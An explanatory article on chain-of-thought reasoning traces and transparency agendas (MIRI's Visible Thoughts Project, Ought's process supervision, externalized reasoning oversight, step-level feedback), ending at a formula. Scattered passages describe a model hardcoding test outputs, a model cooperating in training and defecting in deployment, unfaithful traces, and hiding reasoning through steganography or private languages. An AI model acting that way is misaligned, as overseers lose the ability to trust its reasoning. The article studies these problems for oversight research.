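# Inspectable reasoning in machine learning systems: transparency agendas and visible reasoning traces

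## What a reasoning trace is and how models came to write one

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is text that a language model writes before it answers a question or between actions. Like a person's rough working, it contains partial results, plans and corrections. The leading AI systems of 2026 routinely write such traces, which can run to thousands of words for a hard question. Developers trained models to do this mainly to improve their performance on mathematics, programming and other difficult problems. Safety researchers care about traces because, if a system does its reasoning in writing, people can read it and may catch a mistake or a plan to deceive them before it causes harm. Whether they can rely on the trace depends on how the text relates to what the system computes.

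### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and produces new numbers for the next layer. The numbers inside the network are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The software adds that token to the end of the input and runs the network again, until the reply is complete.

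A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it has about as much room for computation when the next token finishes a cliché as when it answers an exam question. If it must answer in one forward pass, it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as part of the reason why language models of the time did badly at long addition and at predicting a program's output.

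*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a worked example in the prompt can help a model solve a problem it otherwise gets wrong. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. The model answered 27 when the prompt called for the answer alone. When the prompt also included a similar problem with its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

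In the direct version, the layers have to do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass, without writing down the 3. In the worked version, the model writes the 3 as a token, which becomes part of the input to every later pass, so it only has to add 6. In a standard model, writing a token is also the only way to send a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer for further processing.

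Current models get a sum this small right without writing out any working. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that they still cannot solve a complex problem in one step, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) compares this to a person multiplying 13 by 17, which few people can answer at once but most can work out.

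Writing out the steps also reduces errors. Gwern's essay *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) illustrates this with a toy model in which a problem takes n steps, each step is correct with probability P, and any error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then Pⁿ. For five steps, that is about 59% if P is 0.9 and 95% if P is 0.99, so even a modest improvement in each step makes a correct answer much more likely, and smaller steps are easier to get right. The toy model doesn't account for noticing an error and going back, which later systems learned to do.

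### From a text game to reasoning models

Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Many of them used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which it continued whatever story the player typed. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems, but players found that it could often solve them if they had a conversation with a character who worked through the problem step by step. Gwern's directory of sources on "inner monologue" lists a thread from the forum 4chan in which the arithmetic tutor was a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

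Some of these experiments were elaborate. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a LessWrong forum post, describes how a player got GPT-3 to add up a list by splitting the job between two sessions of the game, one to return the next number and one to keep the running total. The method was slow, and the model still struggled with large additions. A commenter pointed out that in such demonstrations the human can end up doing much of the task through the prompt.

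The model had to be prompted to write out its steps, even though they helped a great deal. Gwern speculates that this is because people rarely show their working in ordinary text, so a model that imitates such text goes straight to an answer, which it can only guess.

Academic work on written steps goes back further, to at least 2017, but it relied on training models with worked solutions. Nye and colleagues continued this approach by training models to use a "scratchpad", a stretch of text before the answer, with examples that spelled out each operation. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad recorded the 6 and the carried 1 before moving on to the tens. Models trained on numbers of up to eight digits failed completely on nine and ten digits without a scratchpad, but with one, larger models did better. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised a trained model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. The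 benefit depended on having enough examples. After training on only 374 real Python problems, the model predicted the programs' output correctly 10% of the time directly and 5% with a scratchpad.

Wei and colleagues showed that large models could write out reasoning steps for new problems without extra training if the prompt included eight worked examples. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model on a set of grade-school word problems. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they wrote none.

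The same researchers also tested which features of the text improved the answers. In one variant, models printed a row of dots in place of the steps, which added tokens but no content. In another, models wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did much better than answering directly. So in these models the steps had to come before the answer and have some content to help much, which is decent evidence that the text contributed to the answer and was more than a commentary on it.

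Examples soon became optional too. Users could simply ask a model to "think step by step", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

Developers next began training models to write out their reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it responds. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. At launch, OpenAI reported that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. Models like o1 are now called reasoning models.

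The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe a few months later, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to copy in this stage of training. The instructions only told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and simple rules scored each attempt on whether the answer was right and whether the format was correct. The training method then compared each score r with the rest of its group:

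A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 are in the proper format, each right attempt has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An attempt's A applies to all of it, including the trace, but the score does not depend on what the trace says.

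Even so, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens over the course of training, and R1-Zero began to check its results and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections. Its average accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek never asked for long or self-critical reasoning, but the model developed it because such reasoning led to right answers more often.

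### Reading activations and reading text

A researcher who wants to know what a model is doing can look at its activations or its text. The activations are the computation itself, so in principle they contain everything, but they are an enormous quantity of unlabelled numbers, and working out which pattern corresponds to which idea is a research field of its own. A person can read text directly, and so can a second model, which makes it feasible to check far more text than people could alone.

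The drawback is that a trace contains only what the model wrote. A calculation that fits inside one forward pass may appear in the trace only as the token it produced.

Scratchpads and chains of thought were readable because they were written in ordinary language, and the researchers who developed them treated this as a bonus. Nye and colleagues used the scratchpads to find common errors and adjust the format. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer was still an open question. Meanwhile, some safety researchers were pursuing readable reasoning for its own sake. One of them, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), launched a project on it in 2021.

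### Raw traces and summaries

The "thinking" that users see in a commercial product is usually not the trace. When o1 came out, ChatGPT displayed some details of its reasoning but withheld the raw tokens. The software developer Simon Willison expressed annoyance at this in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their raw traces from the public, OpenAI partly for competitive reasons. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the text Anthropic returns is a summary of the reasoning and never the raw chain of thought. Many of its models return the summary only if the developer asks for it, though the customer pays for the reasoning either way. DeepSeek released its R1 models for anyone to download, so people who run them can read everything they write.

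It is easy to confuse a reasoning trace with a summary of one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought for anyone to look at. OpenAI had actually released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. A summary may well be easier to follow than the original, but a reader who has only the summary has to worry about whether it matches the trace as well as whether the trace matches the computation.

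### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a person can follow the trace. R1-Zero's traces had poor legibility because they sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. A mixed-language trace could still be an accurate record of the model's reasoning, and a bilingual reader might have little trouble following it.

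Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. The model rejects an applicant, writing in its trace, in clear English, that the job needs continuity and the applicant has a two-year gap in employment. Someone resubmits the application with only the name changed, and the model accepts it. The first trace was legible but unfaithful, because it omitted the name, which changed the decision.

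Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in correct answers and found the steps sound in all but two, where the model got the right result by coincidence. This is reassuring about the quality of the arithmetic, but checking a trace's logic doesn't establish that the model reached its answer by those steps, since a valid argument can accompany an answer the model had already reached for other reasons.

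Work from 2025 gives reason to doubt this. Quanta Magazine describes a study of openly available reasoning models in which between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. In other work that year, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. These results are in tension with the 2022 finding that rows of dots did not help, but the models and tasks were different, and text can help a model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model got there. The researchers Quanta interviewed also accepted that negative results from smaller open models may not apply to the best commercial ones.

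Monitorability is how well a monitor, meaning a person or a second model that checks for misbehaviour, can infer a given property of a model's behaviour from the evidence it is shown. It depends on both the property and the evidence. In the hiring example, the trace doesn't help a monitor determine whether names affect decisions, but comparing the two decisions shows that they do. A trace can be useful to a monitor even if it leaves out most of what the model computed. For example, if a coding model writes that the tests only check one output file, and that it will therefore put the expected values there by hand, the monitor can flag the cheating.

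## MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, 2021 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, that studies how humanity could survive the creation of AI smarter than people. In November 2021 it offered $1.2 million in prizes for long text adventures in which the author also wrote down the thinking behind each turn of the story. MIRI wanted to train a language model on these texts.

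MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" could make them more understandable. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the announcement and added that the training might also make models more capable, though this wasn't the goal. The thoughts had to come before the text they concerned and help shape it, rather than comment on a story already written.

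### Thought-annotated dungeon runs

A dungeon run is the record of a game between two people. The dungeon master invents the setting and describes what happens, and the player decides what one character does. AI Dungeon, the game in which players had discovered that GPT-3 could do arithmetic step by step, already used a language model as the dungeon master, but nobody could see how the model arrived at its story text.

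MIRI's guide for authors divided each step of a run into six parts. The dungeon master thinks, writes a "prompt" (the passage of story that the player reads), and briefly notes any new facts it introduced. The player then types an action, the dungeon master works out what the player meant, and the step ends with an "outcome" that restates the action as part of the story, so that "I try to run" becomes "You try to run". Most of the words in a run were in the thoughts before the prompt. The system's operators would be able to read the thoughts, but players would not.

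Authors used different brackets to mark different kinds of thought. Two of the kinds, Watsonian and Doylist, are named after the narrator and the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. A Watsonian thought explains an event from inside the story. For example, Holmes met a thief in an alley because the thief was on his way back from the pub. A Doylist thought gives the writer's reason for the same event, which might be that the characters were stuck and needed a new clue.

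| Kind of thought | Marking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the fictional world ("Watsonian") | Plain text | Lior has had the tour, so he will know who is shouting |
| Reasoning about the story or the player ("Doylist") | (Parentheses) | The shout is there to introduce the premise |
| Facts to remember for later | [Square brackets] | Morven is a Fire mage |
| Noticing that the thinking itself has stalled | {Curly braces} | There is no obvious way forward, so back up and rethink |

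An author could combine the markings. For instance, a note that the quest was of medium length went in both square brackets and parentheses because it concerned the story and would matter later.

The announcement included the opening of a sample run set in a magical academy under attack by zombies. The protagonist, always called Prota in the thoughts, is a new student who hears a shout while walking to breakfast with a roommate, Lior. The player asks what it was. In the thoughts that follow, the dungeon master decides that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive first-year student who has just found a zombie and is about to attack with fire, out of sight. Lior recognizes the voice and knows that Morven is a Fire mage, but he doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry about Morven starting a fire. The prompt comes after these thoughts. In it, Lior says that it sounded like Morven and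 hopes the academy isn't about to burn down.

A player who reads this passage learns about a reckless classmate. Someone who also reads the thoughts learns about the zombie and why Lior doesn't mention it. MIRI hoped to have this kind of access to a model.

### The cost of 30 million words

MIRI expected an average step to contain about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of prompt, plus a few words for the player's action. At roughly 300 words a step and 1,000 steps a run, one run comes to 300,000 words, as long as several novels. MIRI guessed that it would need about 100 runs, or 30 million words. It estimated that a run would take a skilled author two months and the full dataset about 20 author-years. The world had to respond coherently to what the characters did, but the writing did not have to be good enough to publish.

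MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten acceptable runs. It offered a further $1 million, or $10,000 a run, to whoever showed that they could produce the next 100. MIRI was willing to split this money between several groups and to pay it before all 100 runs were finished if convinced that a group's process would scale. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, or people he appointed, would decide which runs were acceptable.

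The prize budget was a serious commitment for MIRI, equal to roughly a fifth of a year's expenses. The organization spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million annually from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024).

### The training plan and the tests of success

MIRI planned to take a large existing model, such as GPT-3 or Google's T5, and train it further on the runs. The model would have two modes. One would read the recent history of the run and predict the dungeon master's next thought. The other would read the same history plus that thought and predict the next passage of story. If h is the history, t the thought the author wrote and s the story text that followed, training would try to reduce two quantities:

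thought loss = −log p(t | h)

story loss = −log p(s | h, t)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the words the author wrote. This measure, called log loss, is larger when that probability is lower. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word given 0.01 adds 4.6. After training, the first mode would write its own thoughts and the second would turn them into a story.

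There is some reason to expect a model trained this way to use the thoughts. In the academy example, the name Morven first appears in a thought. The earlier story alone doesn't supply the name, so the model can lower its loss on Lior's next line by using the thought. The incentive is weaker where the earlier story already makes the next passage easy to predict, because the model can then do well without the thought. Soares acknowledged that nothing in the plan constrained how the model produced the thoughts themselves.

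MIRI had two tests in mind. In one, an untrained observer would read the thoughts and try to predict what would happen next in the story, and sometimes explain why something had happened. In the other, an operator who disliked where the story was going would edit the thoughts to see whether they affected what happened later. For example, the operator could replace the zombie with a burst pipe, then check whether Lior and Prota later ran into a flood or still ran into zombies.

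The editing test seems to me the more informative design in principle, because thoughts could predict a story well without influencing it, if the model produced both from the same hidden plan. Editing the thoughts distinguishes this case from one in which they do influence the story. Even so, a model could respond to every edit and still have other reasons for its choices that it never wrote down.

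### Why MIRI tried it

Soares did not expect the project to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that he had little hope for any plan he knew of for a good future, including plans that rely on AI systems having thoughts people can interpret. But many researchers' proposals did rely on this, for example by assuming that people would be able to inspect an AI's thinking and catch early signs of deception. He and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how much of their thinking modern systems could do in readable text.

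MIRI chose text adventures because language models were better at writing English paragraphs than at almost anything else, and because a reflective author can say a fair amount about why a story should continue in a certain way. Soares contrasted the Visible Thoughts Project with Circuits, a research programme led by Chris Olah that tries to understand neural networks by examining their internal workings directly. He called the project less ambitious than Circuits and presented it as a different approach on which progress might also be possible, without arguing that it was better.

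In the same period, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, started from a similar worry and posed the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. A participant in the online discussion of ARC's work explained that ARC wanted a method that would succeed in the worst case, where the AI understands the world in ways far more sophisticated than ours and entirely alien to us. The Visible Thoughts Project aimed to make that case less likely by encouraging AI systems to think more like people. According to the participant, MIRI doubted that anyone could solve the worst case.

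Soares also hoped the prize would attract someone who could build and run a team of writers with little supervision, because he thought MIRI had more ideas than people able to carry them out. MIRI was likely to offer such a person a job. This helps explain why the largest prize was for scaling up production and why individual authors were, in a sense, a secondary concern.

Soares thought that training on annotated thoughts might improve a model's capabilities, at least by making its stories more coherent and its fictional worlds more consistent, and that the technique might generalize beyond stories. MIRI's policy was to try such work in-house before doing it publicly, so it first attempted the project privately in mid-2021, but progress was too slow. Since other people were publishing related results and the likely gains in capability looked modest, MIRI decided to run the project publicly.

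### Objections from readers

The announcement drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong, where many commenters liked the idea but quite a few disliked the design. The most common complaint was about length. A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, offered to help train the model for free. But she pointed out that a run would fill about 600 pages, while language models of the time could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, enough for perhaps five steps. She argued that many short, varied examples teach a model more than a few long ones, and that it would be easier to find 1,000 people to write 60 pages each than 100 people to write 600.

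MIRI replied that long stories are easier to write per page, since an author with only 100 steps has to plan a plot that develops quickly whatever the player does. It also wanted to prepare for future systems with longer attention spans, which it considered more worrying than those of 2021. The notes in square brackets were partly meant to let a model leave itself reminders across a long story. But MIRI also said it would be delighted to get coherent short runs and would pay for them in proportion. It suggested a non-binding figure of $2,000 for a run of 100 steps.

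The EleutherAI researcher also objected that the project was supposed to be a pilot for something more general, yet would take years and cost over a million dollars. MIRI's reply did not really address this. Others proposed cheaper ways to start, such as using a computer to generate worked solutions to simple mathematics problems, or paying people to annotate existing stories. I find it hard to see why MIRI needed the full dataset to learn whether the basic idea worked, and its own plan allowed for testing first with fewer or shorter runs.

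Other readers doubted that the thoughts would reveal anything. One commenter wrote that a model could predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, so reading the thoughts would tell people nothing about how it produced the story. Another worried that users would mistake a fluent explanation for the real computation. People in the thread replied that a story that comes after a thought can depend on it, and they also pointed to the editing test. This is a fair answer to the objection that the thoughts wouldn't affect the story, but it doesn't explain where the thoughts themselves come from. A commenter also compared the project with the work of Ought, a nonprofit that wanted to split tasks into smaller written steps so that the answer would have to depend on them.

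The human writers posed a similar problem, because they might invent reasons for a passage they had already written. Yudkowsky and his co-author had taken turns on the sample run, so the same person never wrote both a thought and the prompt that followed it. If a thought left out something important, the other writer noticed at once. One reader suggested removing the thoughts from a finished run, having a second team make up new ones, and testing whether judges could pick out the originals. If they couldn't, the dataset might teach a model to produce convincing explanations whether or not they were true.

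Would-be authors worried that they could spend months on a run and then find all ten places taken or their work rejected, since only the first ten runs would earn $20,000. The $1 million prize came to about 3.3 cents a word, and one commenter noted that most fiction publications paid 6 to 10 cents.

### What MIRI received and why it stopped

MIRI soon began paying $20 a step for partial runs. In its newsletter the following month, MIRI pointed authors to the first successful partial run, which by January 2022 had reached 266 steps, about a quarter of a full run, and earned its team $5,320.

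By March 2023, MIRI was no longer offering the $20,000 prizes. New authors received $100 for a sample of six to eight steps with an outline, $50 for five more steps if the reviewers liked the sample, and then a contract at $10 a step. An author would therefore earn about $10,000 for a complete run of 1,000 steps, half the original prize, but no longer had to write hundreds of pages before learning whether MIRI would accept them. *Open Thread 262*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shared the call for writers with a wider audience. MIRI stopped recruiting in October 2023.

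MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* announced the end of the project. MIRI had hoped to build a new type of training data and to find someone who could create an organization to produce it, but "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also changed in the meantime, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI did not say how many runs were finished or mention any model trained on them. The project failed at the data-collection stage, and the newsletter therefore offers no evidence on whether the original hypothesis was right.

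MIRI's priorities had also changed. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and would now focus on public communication and policy. It did not give this as the reason for closing the project, though the change probably weakened the case for continuing.

### Human thoughts and rewarded thoughts

A few months after the closure, OpenAI released o1, and models that wrote out their thoughts became a commercial product. Models had learned enough from ordinary text that a few worked examples in a prompt, and later reinforcement learning, could get them to do this without 30 million words of annotated fiction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that even prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into natural language.

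MIRI's training would have rewarded each thought for matching what a human author wrote. That would have kept the thoughts in normal English and close to human ways of thinking, but a model can reproduce a person's reasons without basing its output on them. R1-Zero's score did not depend on what its trace said, so the model could write anything that led to right answers. Compared with MIRI's approach, this puts more training pressure on the model to use the text it writes, but less on it to keep that text readable.

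R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was a mild case of the second problem. *o1 is a bad idea*, a forum post about OpenAI's model, warns of a more serious case, in which a model develops a private language because it helps to earn reward. The post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that reinforcement learning shows signs of being done properly when models stop thinking in English.

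Soares was right that visible thoughts could make models more capable, but he mainly expected better stories, and the largest known gains came in mathematics and programming. MIRI also predicted, in its replies on LessWrong, that this kind of transparency would spread only if other developers found it useful for their own purposes. They did, but they have a commercial reason to keep traces readable only as long as readability helps them.

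## Proposals to oversee the steps of reasoning instead of the answer

While MIRI was paying writers for thoughts that a model could imitate, other safety researchers proposed checking a system's reasoning one step at a time on tasks where people can't grade the answer. For example, nobody can grade a thirty-year forecast of a vaccine's effects until the thirty years have passed, but an expert can examine the assumptions and evidence behind it today.

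### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought's approach was factored cognition, which means breaking a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own. A person can then show a model how to do a subtask, or grade its attempts, without judging the whole task. In April 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* turned this into a general argument about machine learning. It distinguished outcome-based systems, which developers adjust as a whole until the final results score well, from process-based systems, which developers build from steps that people understand and supervise step by step.

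People often trust a result because they understand the procedure behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and plan were well understood, although nobody had watched an earlier copy unfold in space. Ought gave the example of a literature review on whether iron supplements would help. A person might define the question, search for studies, ask whether each one was a randomized trial on people like them, discard those that fail and summarize the rest. An overseer can check each of these decisions without knowing whether iron supplements help.

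Ought expected outcome-based training to make AI good at tasks with quickly measurable results, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, long before it could help with policy or long-range forecasting. Ought also feared that systems would game their scores, because any measure of success only approximates what people want, and a capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job. An outcome-based business adviser would learn to do whatever turned out to raise returns, while a process-based one would learn to propose decisions that a well-informed supervisor judges to be good in advance.

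Ought credited these ideas mainly to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato, who also led one of the experiments described below. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a later forum post, the idea is now also called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", or MONA. Training is myopic in that it rewards each action regardless of what happens afterwards, but the overseer who approves the action still considers its long-run effects.

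Ought acknowledged the plan's main weakness. A developer can almost always improve a given score by training the whole system end to end, and after a while the components no longer do what their labels suggest. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Ought suggested that a process-based system could resist this pressure by including a component that rejected any change that blurred another component's role, but admitted that this defence was fairly fragile. A reader asked why anyone would include that component when they could get better results without it. The essay offers no good answer beyond the hope that early trouble with AI would make people want the safer design.

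Another reader doubted that readable parts make a system easier to predict. A program with thousands of lines of human-written code can fail in ways its programmers never imagined. A learned system may be easier to predict if you know what its developers trained it to achieve and in what environment. On this view, people should spend their limited time on specifying the outcome better.

### One question in checkable steps

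Ought tested its approach on Elicit, its AI research assistant. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how they used a language model to determine from reports of clinical trials whether each trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was.

Elicit's existing method picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and asked the model to answer from it. It correctly identified whether a placebo was used in 71% of 48 test trials and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials. The researchers could check the two steps separately to see what had gone wrong. In 10 of the 14 trials where the method missed a placebo, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of one, so the error came from the choice of paragraph.

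They then wrote a longer program, modelled on how they read such papers themselves:

1. Find the arms of the trial (the groups that received different treatments), describe each one, and ask whether any looks like a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in.
2. Ask what each paragraph of the paper, taken alone, indicates about a placebo, and combine the answers.
3. Combine the verdicts from the arms and the paragraphs.
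4. To describe the placebo, rank the paragraphs by relevance and answer from the best few.

An overseer of this program sees the input and output of every substep. They might check one call by reading a single paragraph and deciding whether it mentions a placebo, which takes seconds and doesn't require judging the rest of the paper. Accuracy rose to 98% on the yes-or-no question and 65% on the description.

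The records also showed that almost all the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from asking about each paragraph. Whenever the program tentatively identified a placebo arm, it also decided that participants might have known which group they were in, and so it gave the verdict "unclear". A large part of the program therefore contributed very little, which could not be seen from the 98% score alone. This shows the value of being able to inspect the steps, but also that a procedure can look like sound human reasoning when only some of it affects the answer.

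The researchers also tried a crude search for keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label". It scored 94% on the yes-or-no question but only 10% on the description, so the elaborate program was useful for this harder part of the task. On two other tasks, accuracy rose from 53% to 70% for reporting how well participants stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about papers on language processing.

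All this depended on a developer who already had the right answers and used them to find the faulty steps. The argument for process supervision is mainly about questions without known answers, which the case studies don't test. Factored cognition also assumes that good answers to the parts add up to a good answer to the whole. Reppert and colleagues cite Press and colleagues (2022), who found that when a model had answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Writing out the reasoning lowered that share.

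### Lanham's externalized reasoning oversight

Ought's steps were separate calls to a model, and a human programmer decided what information each call received. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham, a machine learning engineer on a training programme for alignment researchers, proposed overseeing the chain of thought that a single model writes by itself, which she called externalized reasoning oversight. The model would have to reason in text, and people or software would read that text before acting on the answer.

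The proposal is meant to detect a model that behaves well for bad reasons. Suppose a model works out that it will gain more freedom to pursue its own goals if it cooperates during training and waits until deployment. Its answers during training would be the same as an honest model's, so an overseer could not tell the two apart by reading only the answers, but might by reading the model's plan. Lanham also wanted to catch reasoning in which a model seeks power or tries to preserve itself as a means to some other goal.

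Overseeing the steps of reasoning works only if the written reasoning is authentic. Lanham defined the term loosely as whatever people would need in order to trust that reasoning they disapprove of couldn't go undetected. In the comments, an Ought staff member defined it more specifically as reasoning that is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. A trace can fail on completeness alone. If a model accurately writes out nine steps but performs a tenth in its activations, the missing step may be the one that matters.

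Lanham's first research task was to develop tests of authenticity. As in MIRI's editing test, researchers could change a step and see whether the answer changed. She had drafted some tests but thought that even together they were far from foolproof. She kept them in a separate document, with a link that worked only after the reader deleted a word from it, to prevent web scrapers from collecting them as training data for the models they were meant to test.

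The next task was to build models that would pass. One idea was to use a network with fewer layers, which can do less in a single forward pass and so depends more on the written steps. Another was to train a second network to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through the reasoning, and to penalize the model whenever the prediction was correct. This should make the model less likely to settle on an answer before writing out the argument. Lanham wanted such models to perform about as well as ordinary ones, since few developers would adopt them otherwise.

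If the trace is authentic, an automated monitor could scan it for deception or power-seeking and block the model's action. Developers could also train the model on human approval of its reasoning, but Lanham was wary of this because the model might learn to hide reasoning that people dislike, perhaps by encoding messages in innocent-looking text (steganography).

### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that a dangerous AI may never have a thought worth flagging. People have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, by changing their environment for other purposes. An AI that designs a fusion power generator might likewise do great harm as a side effect it never considers. The overseer would have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan alone to notice the harm. Lanham replied that her proposal was about reasoning people would disapprove of, and that other ways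 for AI to go wrong would remain even if it succeeded. That is a fair answer, but it means that a monitor that catches bad intentions could easily miss a harmful plan made without them.

Another commenter worried, as some of MIRI's readers had, that the written reasons might not be the model's real reasons. Lanham hoped that her tests would expose reasoning that played no part in the conclusion. She added that splitting the reasoning between separate contexts might help by making it harder for a model to sustain a long argument for a conclusion chosen in advance. A third reader suspected that the whole difficulty lay in devising the tests, because establishing that a trace was complete and faithful would go a long way towards eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center had found very hard.

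A commenter from Ought supported Lanham's agenda but saw an important difference between their approaches. Lanham left open whether developers would train the whole chain of reasoning on its results, while Ought refused to do this. Ought gave each step only part of the context, hoping that the important information would then have to pass through text that people could check. A reader predicted that a model trained on whether its conclusions are correct would gain by packing more meaning into each word, leading to the kind of private language that a critic of o1 later warned about. A penalty for unusual language might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning.

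The same reader thought that readable reasoning would be uncompetitive in many fields, since people can make many decisions they struggle to explain. Someone replied that mathematics and programming are unusually easy to put into words, and that success there might be enough to transform the economy. After joining Anthropic, Lanham said in an interview that she had become more worried that ordinary progress in AI would make the approach useless, but she still thought a few people should bet on chains of thought remaining in use. She also worked on the kind of tests she had called for, which Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* presented in July 2023.

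### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London startup founded in 2022, wanted the whole system to work in readable steps. In February 2023, its *Cognitive Emulation* proposed AI that would play chess well for the same reasons people do. The AI would copy the logic of human thought, and either neural networks or conventional software could carry it out. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding why, and wanted to use as little of it as possible and keep a record of where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label any code that lacks the usual memory protections.

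Such a system would be built from a human procedure for doing a task. Overseers would check how each part works and what it can do, because Conjecture wanted to know the limits of a system's abilities before anyone used it. As a test, the AI should be able to replace a person in any safety scheme, with the scheme working much as before.

The plan assumes that people can write down enough of how they think. This is a serious difficulty, since experts in many fields can't say how they reach their best judgements. Conjecture acknowledged that much of human intuition is poorly understood, and so counts as Magic. Conjecture also accepted that its path to advanced AI would be slower. It mentioned Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a great deal of specialized human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a simpler system that learned chess through training.

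Readers asked what Conjecture planned to build and why anyone would choose it over a stronger black box. The company had said it would withhold most technical details because other developers were racing towards more powerful AI. A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described libraries of small, task-specific models that would work alongside ordinary software and a human operator. Users would be able to read and edit the steps. Neither document reports an experiment, so it is hard to say how well the idea would work. By the end of 2024, it had become a more distant goal. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) made cognitive emulation the last of five phases, after new programming languages and other infrastructure.

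### Feedback on steps in mathematics

Mathematics was convenient for comparing the two kinds of supervision because researchers can check the final answer and people can mark the working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared them on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others imitated solutions written by people, or learned from labellers who marked where the reasoning first went wrong.

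Both approaches led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and feedback on answers required much less labelling. But getting the steps right required feedback on steps or a learned judge whose scores resembled such feedback. The best methods reduced the rate of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. A judge trained only on final answers also learned to score the steps fairly well, perhaps because it is easier to recognize sound reasoning than to solve the problem again.

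OpenAI followed with harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Labellers read solutions written by a model and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. OpenAI used these to train a process reward model, which is a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution was the product of these probabilities:

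score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

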